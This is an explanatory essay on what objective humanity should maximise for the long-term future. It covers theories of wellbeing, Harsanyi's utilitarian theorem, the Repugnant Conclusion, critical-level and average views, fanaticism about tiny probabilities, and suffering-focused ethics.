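# What to maximise for the long-term future, and how humanity could choose between rival objectives

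## What it means to set an objective for the whole future

In ethics and welfare economics, an objective for the future is a rule that ranks possible futures from better to worse, so that people can aim for the better ones. "Make the total happiness of everyone who will ever live as large as possible" is an objective, and so is "keep humanity in existence for as long as possible". These two can rank futures differently, since a short, very happy history can rank above a long, miserable one under the first but ranks below it under the second. To maximise an objective is to aim for the future it ranks highest.

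Even describing the far future requires some choice of objective. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) drew graphs of the paths civilisation might take over millions or billions of years, and left the vertical axis unlabelled because several measures could go there. Someone who cares about the total quality of life has to track population, which matters less if they care about the average. Someone who cares most about the worst-off will track inequality, and someone who gives most weight to suffering might see population growth itself as bad.

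An objective determines only which outcomes are better, not what anyone may do to bring them about or who should decide. Suppose a government could settle a new planet a century early by forcing a few thousand people to go. One can consistently think that the resulting future would be better, that the coercion would be wrong, and that the settlers or a world assembly should make the decision instead of the government. Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) argues that effects on the far future matter most, and it defends separate theses about the value of our options and about what we ought to do. The question of who should decide calls for a procedure, such as a vote or a negotiation, that people can use while they hold different objectives or are unsure which moral view is correct (moral uncertainty).

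### How large the future could be

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve. The height of the curve is how much value humanity produces at a given moment, and the width is how long humanity lasts. Total value is average height times duration, so a future that lasts a thousand times as long, at the same average height, is a thousand times as good. This assumes that value comes in amounts that can be added up across time, which some moral views deny.

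The future could be very long even on Earth. The Sun brightens as it ages, and a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rocks, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. Plants will eventually either overheat or have too little carbon dioxide, depending on how strongly weathering responds to temperature. A standard 1992 estimate by Caldeira and Kasting gave them about 0.9 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and got longer spans. If weathering responds strongly, plants that need 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide last 1.35 billion years, and those that need only 1 part per million might last 1.84 billion. If it responds weakly, heat kills the last land plants after about 1.87 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*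 (2025) uses a simpler model and reaches a compatible result, that 1.86 billion years remains plausible for complex life on land and more than one billion is very likely.

These limits are for vegetation. The planet would probably become unbearable for people earlier. Greaves and MacAskill use an older estimate of around one billion years for human habitability, which is still more than three thousand times as long as our species has existed.

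The expansion of space limits how far humanity could spread beyond Earth. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. The calculation assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, which Ord says is not settled science, and nobody knows whether a spacecraft could survive such journeys.

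Greaves and MacAskill, using Newberry's estimates, put the number of future lives at about 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and at 10⁴⁵ if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The larger figures are speculative, but even a small chance of reaching them dominates the expected total. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy to capacity adds 10³² expected lives, far more than the 10¹⁴ that the Earth-bound scenario would add if it were certain.

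### Three theories of wellbeing, and why they drift apart

Most objectives give a central place to wellbeing, meaning how good a life or experience is for the one who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the "for" with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but acknowledges that it is still the standard one.

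On hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. On objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them.

In an old objection to hedonism, a soul must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, whose faint pleasure can last for any length of time. If only the intensity and duration of pleasure count, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Many people reject this conclusion, though some hedonists accept it. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy might really have to make a similar choice, between a few complex minds and an immense number of simple, contented ones.

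In ordinary life the three theories rarely conflict, because money, health and education tend to bring people pleasure, get them what they want and give them access to the goods on the list. *Better Futures* (Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this agreement depends on present circumstances and would break down once a civilisation could design minds. Suppose an engineer has enough power to run one artificial mind. If it is designed for pleasure, it might feel unbroken bliss while wanting nothing and knowing nobody, and so do badly on a desire theory. If it is designed for satisfied desires, it might have thousands of strong wishes that are trivial to grant but feel nothing when they come true, and so do badly on hedonism. On an objective list theory, both minds may be nearly worthless. A civilisation that optimised hard for the wrong theory could therefore lose almost everything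 of value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can do so much damage. They calculate the value of the future by multiplying several factors, each scored from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. This low result depends on multiplying the scores. Someone who thinks that abundant friendship can make up for a lack of variety would average them instead and call the same future quite good.

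A bad choice of objective matters more if later generations cannot undo it. Lock-in is an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power become practically permanent. An existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) is also irreversible, but lock-in can happen in a rich and peaceful world whose inhabitants have no complaints. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so before thinking them through. There is little physical reason to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in five billion, and a million years by about 0.02%. An equally small proportional improvement in what civilisation does with each galaxy would make up for that loss.

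### Comparing outcomes person by person

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the wellbeing of the individuals in it. Suppose two outcomes contain only Ana and Ben, and in both Ana has wellbeing 7 and Ben has 5. The only difference is that in one outcome an ancient forest survives, which neither of them will ever see or hear about. A welfarist considers the two outcomes equally good.

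Freedom can still matter to a welfarist, but only through its contribution to wellbeing. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999) therefore uses a broad notion of wellbeing that includes liberty, understanding and good relationships as well as enjoyment. Some critics would replace wellbeing with *opportunities* for wellbeing, arguing that people are responsible for how they use them.

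Three further principles narrow down the possible rankings.

- **Pareto.** If everyone is at least as well off in one outcome as in another, and someone is better off, the first is better. So (8, 5) beats (7, 5). The principle does not rank (9, 4) against (7, 5), because Ana gains and Ben loses.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping who has which level of wellbeing does not change how good an outcome is. So (9, 3) and (3, 9) are equally good. Blackorby and colleagues treat this as the formal expression of impartiality.
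- **Separability.** The ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Suppose the choice is whether Ana will exist, with wellbeing 6, while Ben's life stays the same either way. On a rule that maximises average wellbeing, adding Ana is an improvement if Ben has 4 (the average rises to 5) and a change for the worse if he has 8 (it falls to 7). The average rule makes Ana's case depend on Ben, so it violates separability.

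Pareto and anonymity together rank some outcomes that neither ranks alone. Pareto alone does not rank (9, 4) against (3, 9), because Ben is worse off in (9, 4) and the other person is better off. But (9, 4) is better than (9, 3) by Pareto, and (9, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 9) by anonymity, so (9, 4) is better than (3, 9). The two principles still leave (10, 5) and (7, 7) unranked. On the total view, which compares sums of wellbeing, (10, 5) is better because its sum is 15 rather than 14, while someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off may prefer (7, 7).

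Separability is practically useful for evaluating all of history because, without it, we might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before we could judge a plan for the year 3000. Ord's area under the curve requires separability between times, so it cannot handle the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

### Linear and bounded value

We can plot value against the number of flourishing galaxies. On a linear view, the graph is a straight line from the origin. Twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, and the millionth galaxy adds as much as the first. If value is bounded, the curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches a limit it never reaches.

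A simple bounded rule gives *x* galaxies the value *x*/(1 + *x*), so one galaxy scores 0.5 and a hundred score 0.99. On this rule, a coin flip between a hundred galaxies and extinction is slightly worse than one galaxy for certain, 0.495 against 0.5. On the linear view, the coin flip is far better, worth 50 against 1. A claim about how much better one future is than another is therefore also a claim about which gambles are better. MacAskill and Moorhouse define such claims through gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between it and extinction is better than the other for certain.

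Linear views imply that a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free and at peace in our solar system, is worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future (one that achieves most of the value that could have been achieved) and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Many people find this fanatical. Views on which value is bounded avoid this implication, but they can become linear in practice. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is full of distant civilisations, then everything humanity does covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve, which is almost straight if the curve is smooth.

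One can instead apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. The ranking of futures can then depend on whether goods and bads go through the curve together or separately. Suppose the curve is x/(x + 1), future A contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and future B contains 5 units of good and no bad. Subtracting the bad from the good first gives A a score of 9/10, or 0.90, and B a score of 5/6, or 0.83, so A ranks higher. Scoring the good and the bad separately and then subtracting gives A about 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and leaves B at 0.83, so B ranks higher.

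Both methods have uncomfortable implications. If one happy star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then under separate scoring, a single star system's worth of misery among 10²² good ones wipes out half of all achievable value. Under joint scoring, a million galaxies of horrors can exactly cancel against a much larger number of good ones, leaving a total of zero, which is as bad as extinction. Adding one more happy star system then raises the total to half of the best possible.

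### Why some people reject maximising

One objection accepts that futures can be better or worse but denies that people are always permitted to bring about the best one. Perhaps a 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a safe and modest future. Risking everyone's life for it without their consent could still violate their rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise say that one may hope for an outcome and yet think it wrong to choose it, and Ord says his framework does not cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Such rights limit the use of an objective without making it pointless, since people still need some way to choose among the acts that rights permit. A more radical critic might deny that outcomes can be good or bad at all. MacAskill doubts that anyone can accept this, because even the critic will want to say that a trillion tortured people would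 be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones.

Other critics doubt that a single ranking exists. A future rich in music may seem neither better nor worse than one rich in coral reefs. If the two were equal, adding one fine symphony should make the musical future better. Many people find that it doesn't, which suggests that the futures are incomparable rather than equal. T. M. Scanlon has a related doubt about single lives. He thinks no theory is ever likely to explain how success in one's aims compares with personal relationships, because too much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do weigh such things, for instance when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from their friends.

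That reply shows that people manage to choose, but not that one option was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that any two prospects can be ranked, and call this "a very substantive assumption". Without that assumption, we can still reject a future that has neither the music nor the reefs. But we would have to choose between the remaining two futures on some basis other than which is better, perhaps by a fair procedure.

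## Maximising total wellbeing

On the total view, one future is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. To find the total, we give each life a number for how well it goes as a whole, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than no life at all. Then we add up the numbers for everyone who ever lives.

Leibniz may have been the first to hold that the good is the sum of wellbeing, and Jeremy Bentham made the idea widely known. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published 1874), Henry Sidgwick saw that if the number of people can vary, this view implies that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. Suppose a planet can support 1 billion people at level 100, 5 billion at level 40, or 10 billion at level 10. The totals are 100, 200 and 100 billion, so 5 billion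 people at level 40 is best, although a population of 1 billion would be happier on average.

The view therefore makes a new happy life as valuable as an equal gain to people who already exist. If the future could hold 10⁴⁵ lives, nearly all the value at stake is in the future. Nick Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste" starts from this point. The best future might also be endless copies of whichever blissful life takes the fewest resources to produce.

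### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Adding up everyone's wellbeing, instead of giving extra weight to the worst-off, needs an argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist Harsanyi (1955) supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He derived a sum from three assumptions about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

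- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, obeys it too.
- If a prospect is at least as good for everyone as another, and better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects.

Harsanyi himself wrote about what individuals and society prefer, but the proof runs the same way for what is good for them.

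Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness requires that we can rank any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same chance of C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

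These axioms let us use gambles to measure how good outcomes are. If we assign a utility of 1 to Ana's best possible life and 0 to her worst, a middling life that is exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.6. The utility of any prospect is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

The proof for two people goes as follows. It uses Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's method with different numbers.

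1. Ana's middling life has utility 0.6 for her, and Ben's has utility 0.5 for him. On the moral scale, the outcome where both have their best lives is worth 1, and the outcome where both have their worst is worth 0.
2. Suppose that "Ana best, Ben worst" is worth 0.4 on the moral scale, and "Ana worst, Ben best" is worth 0.6.
3. Now consider "Ana middling, Ben worst". For Ana this is exactly as good as a 60% chance of her best life and a 40% chance of her worst. Ben has his worst life either way. By Pareto the two prospects are equally good overall, so the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the same reasoning, "Ana worst, Ben middling" is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
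4. Compare two coin flips. In the *together* flip, heads gives both of them middling lives and tails gives both their worst. In the *apart* flip, heads gives Ana a middling life and Ben his worst, and tails does the reverse. Each person has a 50% chance of a middling life in either flip, so by Pareto the flips are equally good.
5. The apart flip is worth half of 0.24 plus half of 0.30, which is 0.27. The together flip is worth half the value of "both middling". So "both middling" must be worth 0.54, which is 0.4 × Ana's 0.6 plus 0.6 × Ben's 0.5.

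The same steps work for any outcome and any number of people, so the value of an outcome is always a weighted sum of individual utilities.

An egalitarian should object at step 4. The together flip always gives Ana and Ben the same outcome, while the apart flip always leaves exactly one of them badly off. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject Pareto for prospects. Harsanyi's defender can ask whom the inequality harms, since neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to prefer one flip to the other. The two sides disagree about whether what matters morally is people's chances or how they end up.

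Another difficulty is that the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that it fails when people's probabilities differ. Suppose Ana supports a space programme because she is sure it will find habitable planets and no minerals, while Ben supports it because he is sure it will find minerals and no habitable planets. Their agreement rests on at least one false belief, so it is much less clear that society should respect it, and such agreements are common in plans for the far future.

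### From a weighted sum to the total view

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 were arbitrary. If Ana's best life is exactly as good as Ben's, and her worst exactly as bad as his, then "Ana best, Ben worst" and "Ana worst, Ben best" differ only in who has which life. Anonymity implies that they are equally good, so each weight must be 0.5. This assumes that we can compare one person's level of wellbeing with another's.

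Harsanyi also gave a more direct argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and chooses rationally on that basis. This observer would pick the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls thought that people who knew nothing about their place in society should not assign probabilities to it, and should make the worst position as good as possible.

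Even with equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of utilities, and Amartya Sen objected that these need not measure amounts of wellbeing. Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people at level 5 then have a total utility of 4.47, while one at 10 and one at 0 have 3.16, although total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. This sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions but gives priority to the worse-off. To reach the total view, we must also assume that people are neutral about risks to their own wellbeing, so that a life at level 10 is exactly as good for someone as a coin flip between 0 and 20, though many people would choose the certain 10.

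Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that "twice as much wellbeing" had no precise meaning before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi was free to define it in terms of gambles, and the dispute with Sen is largely about words. This seems right if gambles are the only good way to measure wellbeing, but there are rival methods. For example, health economists ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another. That method assumes that wellbeing adds up over time, so it cannot settle the dispute either.

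The last gap concerns population size. Harsanyi's theorem compares futures containing the same people, and the total and the average always rank those futures the same way. Separability rules out the average. Together with some technical conditions, it leaves only views that subtract a fixed number, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* lists the conditions. The total view is the one with a critical level of zero, and choosing it requires assuming that adding a life worth living, even barely, makes the world better.

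### Diamond's fairness objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked Harsanyi's assumption that the moral ranking obeys Independence. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same medicine and there is only one dose. If we are impartial, giving it to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ana. But surely the toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

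One reply is that if tossing the coin is better than giving the dose to either of them, it is still better after the coin has landed in Ana's favour, so we should toss again, and so on forever. Diamond's supporters will say that this is silly, since Ben has now had his chance. But that answer makes the history of the toss part of what we are evaluating. "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" is then a different, better outcome than "Ana gets the dose because we picked her", and Independence does not require us to treat them as equally good. John Broome has defended the axiom in this way, counting unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it.

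Counting a fair toss as part of an outcome conflicts with Harsanyi's proof, which assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. If Ana's outcome includes winning a fair toss for the only dose, we cannot combine it with one in which Ben gets the dose without a toss. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) instead separates the imaginary lottery over who one will be from real lotteries over what happens to people. This allows for fairness, but leads to a more general formula than Harsanyi's plain sum.

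### The Repugnant Conclusion

In future A, 10 billion people live at wellbeing level 100, which is a superb life. In future Z, everyone lives at level 0.01, so their lives are barely worth living. A's total wellbeing is 1 trillion. Z's total equals that with 100 trillion people and exceeds it with any more. On the total view, therefore, a large enough Z is better than A. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984.

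Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches the same conclusion without starting from the total view, which makes the conclusion harder to treat as a simple refutation of that view. In the version below, no one who exists in A loses anything until the second step.

- **Start from A.** Raise everyone from 100 to 101, and add 200 trillion people at level 0.001. Everyone in A gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living and harm nobody. It is hard to see how the result could be worse than A.
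- **Equalise.** Bring all of these people to level 0.01. The average rises from about 0.006 to 0.01, the total rises from 1.21 trillion to 2 trillion, and inequality disappears. This looks like an improvement.

The result is Z, which has just over 200 trillion people. If Z is better than an outcome that is no worse than A, then Z is better than A.

The equalising step may look suspicious because it takes nearly everything from the original 10 billion people, but we can reach the same result in smaller steps. We start with A again and add another 10 billion people at level 60, which makes the average 80. We then equalise at 81, so that 20 billion people have very good lives. Each time we repeat the process, the population doubles and everyone ends up at 81% of the previous level. After 44 rounds, there are more than 10²³ people, all below level 0.01.

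The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that the argument works only if we can compare all the populations involved. Someone who denies this, or denies that "better than" is transitive, can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. Others reject the first step or the second.

The total view also has a worse implication, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A future containing any number of people in agony can be better than A, provided it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Bad intuitions about large numbers might explain away our dislike of Z, but accepting this conclusion also means accepting that enough of these lives can make up for the agony.

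### The average view and its relatives

The average view avoids Z, because adding many barely good lives lowers the average. But it gives bad results in other cases. Suppose ten people live at level 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75. The average view therefore implies that it is better to add one person whose life is worse than nothing than to add ten people with good lives. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The view also implies that a world with one person at −100 would improve if we added a million people at −99.

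Some economists and philosophers have tried to combine the total and average views. On a variable-value view, an extra person adds a lot when there are few people and almost nothing when there are many. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, shows that the standard version, which multiplies average wellbeing by a number that rises with population towards a ceiling, still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. A formula by Ted Sider avoids both the Sadistic and the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a little less weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20 score 118.2, while both at 61 score only 116.5. The formula therefore ranks the second outcome as worse, even though it has more total wellbeing and perfect equality. Sider offered the formula only to show that such a view is possible.

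### Critical levels and critical ranges

A positive critical level keeps Z from ranking above smaller, happier populations. If the level is 4, each person at 0.01 makes the world worse by 3.99. Thornley compares one person at level 5 with three people at level 2. The larger population is better if the critical level is 0 (6 against 5), but the smaller one is better if it is 4 (1 against −6).

A critical level leads to another Sadistic Conclusion. With the level at 4, adding one person at −10 lowers the total by 14 and adding twenty people at 3 lowers it by 20, so it is better to create the miserable person than the twenty whose lives are worth living. Lowering the level makes this less shocking but brings back something like the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough people just above the critical level are still better than A. MacAskill settles for a low but positive level in *What We Owe The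 Future*, according to Plant (2023, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). In practice this differs little from the total view.

Perhaps there is a range of critical levels rather than a single one, and adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, a change is an improvement only if it has positive value at every critical level in the range. This fits the common feeling that some additions to the population don't matter either way. But adding lives within the range can cancel a clear gain. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4. Adding a person at level 10 is an improvement, worth between 6 and 10. If we also add two people at level 0, whose lives contain nothing good or bad, the combined change is worth 10 when the critical level is 0 and −2 when it is 4, so it is no longer an improvement.

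### Are we neutral about making happy people?

Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many people agree. A couple who decide against having a child do not seem to have deprived anyone of anything. Plant thinks this intuition is a serious problem for arguments about the far future, because almost everyone who might live then is hypothetical. We can harm people on the other side of the world because they exist, but he questions whether we can harm hypothetical people any more than we can harm a fictional character like James Bond.

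The slogan is hard to turn into a ranking. Broome showed that adding a happy person cannot always leave the world exactly as good as before. We could add Cara at wellbeing level 5 or at level 100. If both futures were exactly as good as the one without her, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the future with Cara at 100 is plainly better.

Another attempt is to count only certain people, such as those who exist now or those who will exist whatever we choose. Greaves tests the view that only existing people count with a choice between bliss and hell for an entire future population. None of those people exist yet, so the view ranks the two futures as equally good. Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose gives the same result if the choice also determines who is born. Almost any large policy does this after a few generations, because it changes who meets whom and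 when they conceive. Plant takes this to mean that we cannot make the lives of people in the far future go better. But very few people would say that a choice between bliss and agony for future people makes no difference.

A subtler approach is to choose the future in which people fall least short of what they could have had. If Cara could have had a wellbeing of 100 but has 5, she has a complaint of 95. If she never exists, she has no complaint. This captures Narveson's neutrality, but if our only choices are to create Cara at 5 or a different person, Dan, at 100, neither could have been better off, so there are no complaints either way and the futures tie. Christopher Meacham's version avoids this by matching people across futures, so that Dan counts as Cara's counterpart, but it loses some of the simplicity of Narveson's idea.

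One could also refuse to compare futures with different people in them. Bliss and hell would then no longer count as equally good, but hell would still not count as worse than bliss.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory, which he called "Theory X", without any of these defects. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved that no theory can meet all the conditions that most people would place on it. The conditions vary between theorems, but they include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, and ranking an equal population above an unequal one of the same size if the equal one also has more wellbeing. Rejecting the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox is not enough to avoid these results, because several of the theorems rely on avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion instead of on that step.

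Moral theories that include rights and duties face the problem too, because consistency matters to any theory. Arrhenius proved versions of his theorems that concern what one ought to choose and do not use the word "better". *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) considers the worry that our moral beliefs contradict one another and that no moral theory could therefore be justified.

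A less drastic reading is that at least one of the conditions is false. The total view meets all of them except those that forbid the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, and some philosophers see this as a strong argument for the view. The argument is weaker than it sounds because the theorems, which all include such a prohibition, leave out conditions that would expose the total view's other problems. The view would look worse if the conditions also ruled out betting everything on tiny probabilities.

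In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other researchers published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that implying the conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate, that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about why their shared claims are true.

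Several of them distrust the intuition, because people cannot picture 100 trillion lives, may imagine themselves living in A or Z and prefer A, and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. They also argue that the average view has repugnant implications too, once we add people to an existing population. Suppose 10¹⁸ people have already lived at level 0. Adding 10 billion people at level 100 raises the average to about one millionth, while adding 200 trillion at level 0.01 raises it to about two millionths. So the average view also favours the barely good lives.

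Some signatories argue that the choice between A and Z may never arise, because real populations cannot grow without limit. Their argument is reassuring for policy on Earth in the next century, but less so for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy.

Parfit came to think that part of his earlier reasoning was mistaken, because one cannot reject a strong argument just by calling its conclusion implausible. But the signatories do not represent all philosophers. Plant, reviewing MacAskill's use of the statement, says that many still regard the total view as a non-starter.

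### Tiny chances of enormous value

The total view has another troubling implication when we combine it with expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose we can either have future A, with its total of 10¹², for certain, or take a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a total above 10²⁴ and otherwise a total of zero. The gamble has the higher expected total, so on this view it is better. However good the certain future and however small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Capping how well any single life can go does not prevent it, because adding lives can always increase the total.

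Forethought's draft describes an even worse version, in which one option guarantees bliss across a billion galaxies. The other will almost certainly fill a billion times as many galaxies with agony, but has a one-in-ten-million chance of a different outcome. If that outcome is good enough, the total view favours the second option.

One argument for fanaticism doesn't assume that expected value is the right tool for such tiny probabilities. It proceeds by small, sensible-looking steps. Most people would say that a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing, with a 0.1% chance of nothing, is better than an excellent future for certain. Then it also seems better to multiply the wellbeing by ten again and reduce the chance of success to 99.9% of what it was. Forethought's draft continues for 50,000 steps. By then the prize is 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as large as the original future, and the chance of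 getting it is about 2 in 10²². If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this gamble is better than the certain, excellent future.

To avoid the conclusion without giving up transitivity, we have to refuse one of the trades. A bounded view provides a natural point at which to refuse. Under the earlier rule, *x* galaxies are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), so one galaxy for certain is worth 0.5. The first three trades raise the expected value to 0.908, 0.988 and 0.996. The fourth lowers it very slightly, because the value of 1,000 galaxies is already so close to the maximum that having 10,000 is not worth another 0.1% risk.

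Whether this is an acceptable answer depends partly on how we value suffering. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, but there is a limit to how good, fanaticism returns, and a tiny chance of enough extra suffering outweighs a nearly certain utopia. If badness is limited too, extra suffering counts for little in a world that already contains a great deal of it. In MacAskill's example, you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering, and you can do something that creates one barely happy life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If badness is limited, the trillion lives may make so little difference that you should go ahead.

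One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. This removes the reason to take the gambles, but it violates the axioms of expected utility theory. Harsanyi's theorem requires the moral ranking to obey those axioms, so anyone who accepted the total view because of the theorem would need another reason to accept it.

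## Giving priority to preventing suffering

On the total view, enough happiness can make up for any amount of agony. Karl Popper denied this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, quotes the passage, in which he wrote that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He argued that someone in pain has a direct claim on our help, but someone already doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He proposed that we aim to minimise avoidable suffering for all.

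Philosophers turned this idea into a theory called negative utilitarianism. In its strict form, the better of two futures is the one with less suffering, and happiness doesn't count. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Popper later disowned this reading and that few philosophers today take the strict view seriously. Milder views count suffering several times over, or hold that only the very worst suffering cannot be outweighed.

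Suppose we could found a settlement of 1,000 people. Of these, 800 would live at level 10 and never suffer, 199 would live at −10, and one would live a life of torture at −100. The table compares founding the settlement with founding nothing, and then shows what changes if we can raise the tortured person to level 0. On the threshold view in the table, nothing can outweigh a life below −50, and wellbeing otherwise adds up in the usual way.

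| View | Settlement as described | Tortured person spared |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better (+5,910) | Better (+6,010) |
| Suffering counts three times | Better (+1,730) | Better (+2,030) |
| Suffering counts five times | Worse (−2,450) | Worse (−1,950) |
| Threshold view | Worse | Better (+6,010) |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse | Worse |

Giving suffering a finite extra weight only raises the number of happy people needed to outweigh it. Even if suffering counts five times as much, the original settlement becomes worth founding once it has 1,046 happy people instead of 800. On the threshold view, no number of happy people makes it worth founding while the torture continues.

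### Can some suffering never be outweighed?

In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers who side with those who leave are objecting to how the city uses the child, though they may seem to accept the threshold view. He imagines a different child, who suffers in a distant country for unrelated reasons and whose rescue would destroy the city's happiness. In that case he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer.

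He does find a better argument for the threshold view, though he doesn't endorse its conclusion. It assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that separability holds. It also assumes that some number of tortured lives, say ten, is worse than *any* number of lives that fall just short of being worth living, and that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. The proof goes as follows.

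1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones. By separability, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten would be no worse than 10,000. But we assumed that ten tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The same goes for any other number we might have put in place of 1,000, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
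2. Take as many wonderful lives as you like. Enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh them.
3. One tortured life is worse than that trillion, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too.

The total view avoids this conclusion because it implies that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten tortured ones. One could also avoid it by holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps less, because there would still be some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Ten billion is a tiny fraction of the people who might live in the future.

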